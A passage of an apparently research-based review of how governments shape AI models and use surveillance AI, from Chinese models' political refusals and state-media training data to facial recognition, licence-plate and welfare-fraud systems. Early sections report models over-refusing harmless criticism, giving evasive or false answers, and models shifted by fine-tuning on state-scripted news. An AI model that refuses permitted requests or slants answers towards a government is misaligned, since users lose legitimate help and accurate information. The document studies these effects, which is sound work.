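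Models that refuse 42% of plain criticism are still stricter than those censors were. The three models that completed a separate classification test correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time, so the models could tell the difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may be being cautious because the law punishes them for allowing too much but not for refusing too much. If so, developers are in the same position as a security agency for which a miss is far worse than a false alarm, and users lose harmless help as a result.

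Neither study proves that the rules caused the refusals. Liu and colleagues can't rule out that the cause was training data, or safety training on other subjects that also affected political answers. The rules and the data aren't fully separate causes, either, because China's regulations also cover training data. A state that controls the data can produce much of the effect of censorship without a rule about answers. During a 2025 enforcement campaign, the regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable sources.

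### State media in training data

A government can also influence models it doesn't regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026) searched a large public set of training text for long passages that matched news articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese portion and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who removed those sites would miss most of the material.

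To test the effect of scripted news, researchers used it to further train Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta with little Chinese in its training data. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but the version trained on 64,000 articles called China a democracy. Training on other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web text also made the model more favourable, but by less.

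Commercial models behave as if they had learned from similar material. GPT-3.5 answered questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, and human judges read both answers in the same language. They found the answer originally in Chinese more favourable to the government 75% of the time, but chose it only about half the time for questions unrelated to China. The study also compared 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable GPT and Claude models tended to be towards its government in that language than in English.

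The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and people who write in a country's language may simply like their government more than foreigners do. The extra training on Llama shows that state media can cause the effect, but it may not resemble how OpenAI or Anthropic train their models. Together, the results are good evidence that state media has some influence, but they don't show how much of the difference between languages it explains.

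### Governments and models made in democracies

The same methods can test whether American models protect the American government. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the American models refused none of the requests involving Washington or Atlanta, so they showed no sign of shielding their own government, at least for lawful protest. Waight's team also found no clear difference between English and Chinese answers about the American and British governments, but that comparison would miss a bias present in both languages.

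American models sometimes refuse questions about China, although no American law requires them to. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, they refused 23% of the requests set in China. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found low refusal rates for OpenAI's models between July and September 2025 (3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5), but the subjects GPT-4.1 refused included freedom of speech in China. The developers may worry about putting a Chinese user in danger, or safety training may cause the models to react to any mention of repression.

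A refusal by itself is poor evidence of state control. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which asked models about political figures, found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian, as one would expect from domestic censorship. But it also counted some answers as refusals when the model only responded that it had no information about the person.

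These tests cover only political speech. Democratic governments also pressure AI companies over other uses, including military ones, and testing a public chatbot reveals little about the versions that security agencies use.

### Where the influence enters and who can notice it

An operator can add or remove a profit objective or a sponsor in a system prompt within minutes. Training still affects how much the prompt matters, since the same profit paragraph moved o4-mini by 20 points and Claude Haiku hardly at all. A developer could therefore train its models to resist such prompts from other companies, but it has less reason to do so when it sells the advertising itself.

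Flattery learned from ratings and bias learned from state media are part of the trained model, so they remain when someone copies it. Political refusals may also be part of the model, or they may come from a filter around it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek and recorded cases in which the service returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which points to a filter. A filter affects only the provider's own service, but if the refusals are in the model, a foreign company that builds on a downloaded copy may pass Chinese censorship on to its customers without knowing it.

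The effect sizes can't show which incentive is stronger. The 62-point gap in Liu and colleagues' experiment comes from finished models, whose developers may have spent months on compliance, while the 6.8-point effect in the profit experiment comes from one added paragraph.

Users can see an outright refusal and look elsewhere. Evasive answers are harder to spot, and they made up 23% of the Chinese models' political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. False answers are harder still. A user who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo, for example, wouldn't know that an answer calling him a Japanese scientist is wrong. To discover a bias from state media, a user would have to ask the same question in two languages and compare the answers. Flattery is easy to miss because it is pleasant, and a sponsored recommendation looks like ordinary advice unless the company discloses the sponsorship.

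Workers whose accident reports never reach the board are in a worse position than any of these users. They don't see the assistant's prompt or its answer, and may not know that their employer uses an AI assistant.

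## Statistical studies of state facial recognition

Police forces rarely let researchers experiment with their cameras, so researchers have to look for the effects of state facial recognition in other records, such as purchase contracts, news reports, surveys and crime figures. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used contracts and news reports to study whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government prevent unrest, and whether the government's purchases help the companies that make the technology.

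### Police purchases after unrest

The data on unrest came from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. The data covered 9,267 episodes in China between 2014 and 2020: protests, demands (such as for aid or a change of policy) and threats (such as to boycott). The researchers then searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

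The study compared unrest in each prefecture, the level of government below the province, with police purchases there in the following quarter. After a quarter with one standard deviation more unrest, purchases were about 0.20 standard deviations higher. That is, roughly 18 extra episodes of unrest led to 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, and the difference faded in later quarters.

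Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after acquiring facial recognition software, they hired fewer officers and assigned a larger share of new recruits to desk jobs. These changes suggest that police intended to use the software and did not buy it just to appear active.

### Using the weather as an experiment

Unrest and police purchases could rise together even if unrest doesn't cause the purchases. A fast-growing city, for example, might have both more disputes and more money to spend on software. The ideal test would be to cause unrest in randomly chosen cities and record what the police bought, but researchers would not be allowed to run such an experiment.

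Beraja and colleagues instead used differences in weather between cities. If people in many parts of China are ready to protest on the same day, a thunderstorm may keep them at home in one city while they go out in another. Neither the police nor the local economy affects the storm, so the resulting difference in unrest is close to random. If police buy more software after unrest of this kind, economic growth is unlikely to be the reason.

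The researchers used an algorithm to choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with one another and with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. When they used only the unrest that these predictors predicted, the estimated effect of unrest on purchases rose from 0.20 to between 0.35 and 0.38. Those estimates are probably too high, because the method splits the data at random and the median estimate across 100 random seeds was 0.24.

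The method also relies on data about unrest elsewhere, because weather alone is a poor predictor of Chinese unrest. Unrest elsewhere isn't random in the way weather is, since a national wave of protest might worry police in some cities more than in others and lead them to buy software. Storms could also affect purchases directly by damaging the local economy, though adjusting for local income and government revenue hardly changed the result.

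### Whether the software prevented unrest

The researchers checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where police had already accumulated more facial recognition software. Comparing unrest in places with more and less of the software would be misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The table shows how much unrest rose, in standard deviations, when the weather became one standard deviation more favourable to unrest.

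| Technology bought by the previous quarter | Average amount | One standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies | 0.94 | 0.89 |

A one-standard-deviation increase in police software reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter. Combining the software with high-resolution cameras reduced it by more than half, while cameras alone had no detectable effect.

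The last row is a placebo test using facial recognition bought by public banks, hospitals and schools, which don't use it to police protests. If unrest were lower because well-run, modern local governments have more contented residents, these purchases should also go with less unrest. The reduction in this row is small enough to be due to chance.

This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that police use of the software matters. In the simplest version of the analysis, the effect of police software is borderline statistically significant, though it is clearer after adjusting for population. A rough calculation suggests that the gap between the police and the other public bodies could also be due to chance. Unlike the weather, the amount of software isn't random, and police who bought a lot of it may have stepped up other kinds of control at the same time. The researchers tested several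 alternative explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and the career ambitions of local officials, and none of them accounted for the result.

The finding concerns surges in unrest, not its usual level. In average weather, one standard deviation more police software was associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest. This figure may understate the general reduction, because police buy the most software where unrest is likely. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

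GDELT counts only unrest that reaches the news. If police with better surveillance are also better at keeping protests out of the news, unrest would seem to fall when it hadn't. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the GDELT counts are close to those from other sources such as Radio Free Asia. They also got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

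People in China can't vote their government out, and protests and demands are among the few ways they have to correct it. If facial recognition prevents these, it serves the government at the expense of people with a grievance, even if the cameras never misidentify anyone. The government may still see fewer protests as proof that the system works.

### What the companies gained

The third part of the study followed companies after their first police contract. A contract counted as politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after such a contract, companies had produced about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 49%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers, such as shops, and three or four were for government. Before the contract, these companies hadn't been producing software faster than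 others.

Winning any government contract in a tense city might help a company, perhaps through political connections. The researchers therefore compared companies whose first contract came from the police with companies whose first contract came from another public body in a similarly tense place. The police contractors still produced nearly ten more products. Adjusting for the size of the company and the contract reduced the gap to four, which could be due to chance. A version that used the weather to predict unrest also gave four and was more precise. The researchers think the size adjustment goes too far, since a large contract is one of the ways police work helps a company.

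They attribute the commercial software to data access. A company that works for the police may get access to huge amounts of data, such as video from street cameras, and can use it to train products for other customers. Police contractors also wrote more software for storing and managing data, which supports this explanation.

Police contractors were also about three times as likely as the comparison companies to start exporting, a difference of three to four percentage points. This result is based on very few companies, because only 1% of those with a politically motivated police contract, probably no more than a dozen or so, exported anything between 2014 and 2021.

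The label "politically motivated" is a guess based on timing, so a police order for software to catch thieves would get the label if it happened to follow a turbulent quarter. Police contracts that followed quiet quarters also increased commercial software, though perhaps by less, so the study gives better evidence that police work helps these companies than that repression in particular does. Either way, a company can improve the products it sells to shops by helping the police watch the public, which gives it a commercial reason to want more surveillance.

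### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) compiled records of 1,636 international facial recognition deals from 2008 to 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was second with 215.

Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies signed an average of 18 deals each to import surveillance AI, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But after adjusting for income and distance, and compared with its sales of other advanced technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports showed no such pattern.

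Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. A one standard deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of a Chinese deal that year by 7 to 10 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise. The researchers found no such increase in mature democracies, or in purchases of American surveillance AI. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which suggests that some governments were buying both to strengthen their control.

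The quality of elections declined in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues think a government that wants more control may buy cameras and weaken elections at the same time, and they don't claim that the technology caused the decline. The decline was similar but less certain where such governments bought from American companies, so the problem may lie more with the buyer than with the seller.

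One of the 21 countries that bought the most Chinese technology during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. Those numbers are too small to rule out chance.

Announced deals are a rough guide to repression, because an announcement doesn't show how the buyer used the technology. One deal in the data, for example, is for a German company's security system for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. The data also omit secret sales.

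### Whether people keep quiet

Facial recognition could reduce protest because police use it to find the organisers, or because people stay at home for fear that a camera will recognise them. The Chinese contracts don't show which effect is responsible. Experiments on self-censorship offer some evidence that fear deters people, though they concern online or digital surveillance in general, not facial recognition.

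In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Karpa reminded a randomly chosen group that the government could access information about their online activity, then asked everyone whether it was justified to protest for political change, to help Russia avoid sanctions, and for Russia to invade Ukraine (described to half of them as a "Special Military Operation"). The reminder increased the share of "prefer not to answer" responses by 3.3 percentage points on average, mostly because of the question about protest. The reminder made no difference to a harmless question about working long hours.

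People who followed foreign media reacted much more strongly (6.1 points) than everyone else (0.9 points). They were more willing to answer in general, but they may also have known better which answers were risky. A third group, told that encryption protected their answers, was no more open than people who got no message. Promising privacy may therefore do little to undo the effect, although this message may simply have been less striking than the warning.

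Three points is a small effect, but about 30% of people declined to answer the sensitive questions even without a reminder. Some were probably already afraid of surveillance, and others may have had no opinion. The experiment measures only what one more reminder adds in a country where people already know the state watches them.

The effect also appears outside autocracies. Eck, Hatz and colleagues (2021) found in *Evade and Deceive?* that people in Japan were substantially more likely to quit a survey after a reminder that their government can monitor them, even though they lost their payment by leaving. Japan protects free speech by law, so people may hold back even when they have little reason to expect punishment. This supports Foucault's idea that the possibility of being watched is enough to change behaviour.

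*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) compared digital surveillance with the older method of using informers. More than 500 students at two Chinese universities read about a situation close to their campus life that involved digital surveillance, informers, or neither. Reading about either kind of surveillance made students less willing to protest and lowered their estimate of how many others would join in. Informers also clearly damaged students' trust in other people and their view of the regime's legitimacy. Digital surveillance reduced trust only a little and had no clear effect on legitimacy.

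The students were responding to a description and may act differently in real life. To check the result outside the experiment, Xu used a national survey that was under way in August 2015, when explosions in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people and the government sharply increased online surveillance and censorship. People interviewed just afterwards had less confidence that they could speak freely or petition the government. The disaster itself may have shaken their confidence, but people also felt less secure in provinces with more surveillance capacity, which fits Xu's explanation better.

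If Xu is right, recruiting neighbours as informers angers people, which limits how much a state can use them. Cameras and software may deter protest just as well without provoking the same resistance.

### Whether crime falls

None of these studies measured crime, although reducing crime is the usual justification for police facial recognition in democracies. The technology could help police find suspects and deter people who expect to be caught, as Taliaferro (2025) points out in *Facing the Facts*.

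*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) provides the best evidence of a benefit. It covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Because police forces adopted the technology in different years, the researchers could compare changes in crime between cities that had it and cities that didn't have it yet. They found that facial recognition reduced rates of homicide and other serious violence. Cities that adopted it earlier had larger reductions, which suggests that the benefit grows over time. They found no sign that the technology led to over-policing or increased racial disparities in arrests for violent crime.

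Fewer killings would greatly benefit the people the cameras watch, so police facial recognition isn't misaligned merely because it is surveillance. The researchers also tested whether crime had been following similar trends before adoption. But cities choose when to adopt the technology, and a police force that buys it may be improving its detective work in other ways at the same time. The Chinese study used the weather to deal with a similar problem, but the American study had no equivalent.

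Other evidence on crime is weaker and mixed. Gao's student thesis, which used Milwaukee as a comparison, found no link between facial recognition and homicide, robbery, assault or theft, but a comparison with a single city could easily miss a modest effect. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that London had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per person on record. Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, partly credited facial recognition, along with detective work and action against organised crime. He may be right, but one city's total can't show how much each contributed.

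Researchers also disagree about race. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) linked police use of facial recognition to larger racial disparities in arrests. The link alone doesn't show whether the technology widened the disparities or whether police forces with already large disparities were more likely to adopt it. The 268-city study followed cities over time, which helps to separate these explanations, but its reassuring result applies only to violent crime. Facial recognition could leave those arrests unchanged and still widen the gap for minor offences, where officers have more choice about whom to arrest. Johnson and colleagues recommend policies and supervision that guide and sometimes restrict officers' discretion.

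Arrest figures also leave out people whom police stop because of a false match and then let go. There may be many such people when few of those scanned are wanted.

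## Case studies of state surveillance systems in use

Statistics on contracts and arrests reveal little about how surveillance leads to a person's arrest. A case study can follow a single system closely enough to show what data it uses, what makes it flag someone and who acts on the flag. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six state surveillance systems in six countries.

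### How the six systems compare

Sania and colleagues chose surveillance systems with credible evidence of machine learning or similar methods. They also wanted a range of political systems and enough public information in English to work from. They followed each surveillance system through ten stages: the original idea, the public justification, purchasing, design, links to other databases, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards, and what has happened to it since.

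| System | Where | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock licence-plate readers | United States | Record passing cars | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for people on a watchlist | Expanding |
| Smart Check | Amsterdam | Picks welfare applications to investigate | Dropped |
| Lavender | Gaza | Recommends people as military targets | Reportedly out of use |
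| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Flags people as security threats | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Takes metro fares by facial recognition | Expanding |

The researchers found many of the same features that help a government control people in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected the two to differ. Several systems give police access to records that people handed over for other reasons, such as getting a passport. Some rely on a human check that staff skip or rush. Oversight has gaps in both centralised and fragmented systems. A powerful ministry or army can exempt its own system from scrutiny, while a system with thousands of separate owners and users may have nobody clearly responsible for it.

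This doesn't mean that the systems are equally harmful. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later research. They list "widespread data integration" for both the British vans and the Xinjiang platform, but someone flagged by a van usually talks with a police officer, while someone flagged by the platform may end up in a detention camp. Their evidence also suggests that the political system matters. They found outside evaluations of only two systems, the vans and Amsterdam's model, and the only system that officials formally dismantled was Amsterdam's.

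Six cases also can't show how often state systems go wrong, though they are good evidence of how a harm can happen. A system usually gets into a comparison like this because journalists, campaigners or leakers have made it notorious. A risk score that works well is rarely investigated, and a secret system that never leaks can't be studied. The records are also partial. They include leaked screenshots, purchasing notices, testimony and the operators' own statements, and Amsterdam's system is the only one with much public detail about the model and its training data.

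Accounts of surveillance often combine three problems. A system can work properly while officials use it against the people it affects. It can make a mistake. Or an official with access can abuse it for private reasons, against the operator's rules. Each problem needs its own remedy. More accurate software reduces mistakes, but it makes a system for finding dissidents more dangerous. Search logs may deter a police officer from looking up his ex-wife, but they won't prevent a search that his chief has ordered.

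### Xinjiang's policing platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, is the clearest case of a system working as intended against the people it affects. The authorities justified it on security grounds after several violent incidents, including an attack on a market in 2014 that killed 31 people. It became part of what the government calls its "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism", which has subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims, most of them Uyghurs, to heightened repression, according to the campaign group Human Rights Watch.

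The platform combines data from many sources. SecurityWeek lists facial recognition cameras, police checkpoints, bank records, home visits and "wifi sniffers", which detect nearby phones and computers. Sania and colleagues also list medical records, utility records and a database of second-hand cars. Officials also enter information by hand through a phone app, for example that someone has donated to a mosque or preached without permission.

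The platform flags people it rates as potentially threatening, and officials then decide what to do about them. Some of those people have gone to "political education" camps. SecurityWeek reports that experts cited by the United Nations estimated the camps held as many as one million Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim people.

The cameras use advanced image recognition, and some of the software connected to them is meant to detect Uyghur faces. But Sania and colleagues cite reports that the decision to detain someone depends on much simpler technology, which follows fixed rules instead of a trained model's predictions. A government can therefore detain people on a huge scale without especially capable AI if it has a lot of data and officials who act on it.

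Outsiders know about the rules because Human Rights Watch obtained the app in early 2018. Its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reverse engineers the app to identify which behaviour the platform targets. This took 14 months and help from the German security firm Cure53, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group Details How China Uses a Mobile App to Spy*. Because officials used the app, it is strong evidence of what the authorities wanted them to record, but it is weaker evidence of how often a particular entry led to detention. The rules may also have changed since 2018.

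An accuracy test would not reveal what is wrong with this system. If officials use the platform to find people who preach without permission, and it flags someone who does, the match is correct by the system's own standard. The rule applies whether or not these people have ever considered violence, and very few of them may have. Better cameras and cleaner data would only help officials find more of them.

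### A metro fare system and a list of targets

Moscow first presented Sfera as a modern way to pay on the metro by facial recognition. The system also draws on records from public services, local government and passport offices. By 2022, police had detained 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests after identifying them through Sfera, according to figures from the Russian monitoring group OVD-Info cited by Sania and colleagues. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest had yet taken place.

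The count of 141 presumably leaves out people who never contacted OVD-Info. Still, it is direct evidence that police used facial recognition against protesters, while the Chinese purchasing records are only indirect evidence of such use. The case also shows the limits of judging a system by its announced purpose. A reviewer who examined Sfera as a payment system would have asked about fraud and queues and missed how the police used it.

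Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, built a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Its signs of militancy included changing phones or addresses every few months, which many civilians also do in a war. About 10% of its identifications were wrong. A 2024 investigation by *+972 Magazine* reported that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was a man. This check would catch women flagged by mistake, but not civilian men.

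The Israeli military replied, in a statement *The Guardian* published, that analysts verify whether each target meets the criteria in international law and the military's own directives. Both accounts could be partly true, because an army can require a proper review that analysts under pressure then skip. Settling the question would require records of individual decisions. If the reporting is accurate, the system's errors can't be assessed separately from how people used it, since a 10% error rate is far more dangerous when nobody spends long enough to find the errors.

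### Facial recognition on London's streets

British police publish far more about their systems. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, ran live facial recognition three times in 2020, 23 times in 2023 and 231 times in 2025, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026). Zoë Garbett is a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology. She chose her examples to make that case, but most of her numbers come from the police or the mayor.

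Officers draw up a new watchlist no more than 24 hours before each deployment and must delete it afterwards. The list can include people wanted by the courts, people who have committed serious crimes, people under court orders, and offenders under supervision, such as registered sex offenders. The news organisation Liberty Investigates found that the Metropolitan Police's lists contained an average of 105 people under 18. At one deployment in July 2024, the watchlist held nearly 50 faces for every face the camera scanned.

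The table shows the results of three sets of deployments. The first row comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The second row covers a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes it, and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports the trial's one false alert. The third row covers a trial by London's rail police and comes from Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

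| Deployments | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3,000,000 | 10 | 962 |
| Croydon fixed cameras | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| Rail police | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 directly from a match |

The Met's rate of about one false alert per 300,000 faces is far lower than the worst rate the National Physical Laboratory measured, 1 in 6,000. The Met had about one false alert for every 100 arrests. Wrong matches can outnumber correct ones when the targets are very rare. This has not happened on London's streets, because people wanted for ordinary offences are common enough for the cameras to find them regularly. Sussex Police report 61 alerts, all correct, from about 180,000 faces, according to Biometric Update.

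The forces compiled these counts of mistakes themselves, and the counts include only mistakes that an officer discovered. The Met reports that it arrested nobody because of a false alert that year. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and they spoke to the other six for under five minutes.

BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged by the Met's facial recognition were black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Its significance depends on what proportion of the people who passed the cameras were black. If half were black, and every face was equally likely to set off a false alert, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about once in 18 times. If a quarter were black, it would happen about once in 2,400. The makeup of the watchlist also matters.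 Software is more likely to confuse people who look alike, so a list with many black faces would produce more false alerts for black passers-by.

More often, the burden falls on people the system recognises correctly. Garbett reports that in 2025 the Metropolitan Police stopped 925 people after an alert and took no further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. The force counted only 12 false alerts that year, so nearly all of the 925 must have been on the watchlist. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, for example, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three were breaking their conditions, while the other 27 had apparently done nothing new. Many Londoners would accept such checks on sex offenders, but fewer might accept them on a 12-year-old, and accuracy figures cannot settle who should be on the watchlist.

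The Met cites a survey in which 85% of Londoners supported the technology. As the BBC describes it, the question mentioned finding serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk. Over a quarter of the Met's arrests involved violence against women and girls, but according to Garbett the most common offence was some kind of theft. Officers also told her that the lists contained no missing people.

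It is also unclear whether the cameras are a good use of police time. The Met told the mayor that it doesn't collate their costs, and it wouldn't disclose how many officers a deployment needs. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the same officers would have made more arrests by knocking on doors. The rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that did not directly lead to any arrests, so the results depend on where the cameras are and whom they are used to find.

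The best-known mistake happened in February 2024, before the year covered by the Met's report. A camera outside London Bridge station wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, who was on his way home from volunteering with a group that protects young people from knife crime. Officers held him for about 30 minutes, until he showed them a photo of his passport. The public knows about it because he told his story and took the Met to court with the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Met won the case. Someone who didn't pursue the matter would have appeared in the records as one more false alert, if at all.

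Officers are supposed to catch mistaken facial recognition matches before acting on them. Police inspectors found in November 2026 that this doesn't always happen with retrospective facial recognition, in which investigators search for a face from an existing image. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries. Others uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors didn't examine live facial recognition, where the person is in front of the officer.

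Police in London haven't followed Moscow's example. The head of the Met, Sir Mark Rowley, told the London Assembly in November 2025 that the force had not used live facial recognition at a protest and that he would be "nervous about the chilling effects". But he didn't rule it out for a violent protest that many wanted people were likely to attend. For now, a senior officer's judgement is an important part of the difference between the two cities. In November 2026 the Met also began a six-month trial in which 100 officers can use their phones to photograph suspects without consent and compare them with a million custody pictures, according to *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026) in Crow's Nest, a newsletter that follows police surveillance.

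### Licence-plate cameras in American towns

Flock Safety, a private American company, makes cameras that read the licence plates of passing cars. Police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations buy them, and each customer owns the data its cameras collect. The cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities. They can flag a car when its plate matches an entry in a police database, such as the FBI's national one. Officers can also search the stored records to see where a car has been.

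The system can err even when a camera reads the plate correctly, because the database may be wrong. If nobody deletes the entry for a stolen car after its owner gets it back, police may stop the owner. Sania and colleagues warn that national police databases are often out of date, though the newest study they cite for this is from 2013.

Officers have also abused their access. In November 2026 Crow's Nest counted four who had resigned or faced charges over misuse of licence-plate data, and these are only the cases that came to light. An officer who tracks a former partner harms her without serving the police force, whereas misaligned deployment serves the operator. But a force that gives hundreds of people easy access to everyone's movements makes such abuse likely. Officers must enter a reason for each search, but the reasons are often too vague for an auditor to tell a legitimate search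 from an abusive one, and Sania and colleagues report that Flock itself can't detect this kind of abuse.

The same vagueness can hide searches that officers make as part of their job. Sania and colleagues cite a report by the news site *404 Media* that a Texas officer searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that police used the network to watch protesters and activists. *CalMatters*, a Californian news site, reported that police in the state were illegally sharing plate data with federal immigration agencies. In such cases the camera reads the plate correctly, and the officer need not have a personal motive. A town that buys cameras to catch car thieves may end up helping a distant agency pursue people the town's residents would rather protect.

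Responsibility is hard to assign in this fragmented kind of system. Flock can point out that its customers own the data. The homeowners' association that put up a camera has no legal training and may not know who searches its records, and the officer making the search may work in another state. Informal requests between colleagues also let federal agencies get data that state law would deny them.

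Fragmentation does benefit the people affected in one way, because each town can decide for itself. In the autumn of 2026 the council in Ventura, California, voted 5–2 to end its contract for 23 Flock cameras, and Pasadena decided not to renew its contract after months of opposition. Bath, a small city in Maine, voted 8–1 to ban plate readers before anyone had installed any. After another council ended its contract, police in Plymouth unplugged the cameras, according to Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026).

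Residents of Xinjiang have no comparable way to remove the platform. But a town that leaves the network protects its residents only within its own borders, because cameras in the next town still record their cars. The votes are evidence of public distrust, not of the cameras' effect on crime, and Ventura's 23 cameras may have helped solve some crimes.

### The welfare model that Amsterdam dropped

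Amsterdam tried harder than any of the other operators to find its system's mistakes before relying on it. It had good reason to, because the Dutch government had earlier used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. In terms of the flagging rule, the scandal made a false alarm much more damaging for politicians.

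Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam normally handles welfare applications. A caseworker checks each application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes without warning. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to replace the caseworker's initial check, so that fewer people would be investigated and more of the investigations would be justified. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

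Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as the value of their assets, how many addresses they had on file and whether they had claimed benefits before. It left out nationality, gender and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, and Smart Check sent anyone with a risk score above 0.56 to an investigator. Unlike Rotterdam, the city was open about the pilot, which has an entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public government website.

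The people the model would score opposed it through the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables, but in March 2022 it called for the whole experiment to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate, but the city went ahead.

Amsterdam began by testing its welfare fraud model in a trial that had no consequences for applicants. The model scored real applications from the previous year, and human experts investigated those it flagged to see whether it was right. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

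| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests that it was unfair to Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigating, according to the people who checked. When two groups differ like this, an imperfect model can't make all of these measures equal at once, and closing one gap tends to widen another.

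The city had to choose, and it picked the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also tested its human caseworkers, which few operators do. They were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

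To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant had done something wrong and more to cases in which one had done nothing wrong, and did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, most of the gap between the two groups disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

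From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications, this time with real investigations. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, not fewer, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications with something wrong.

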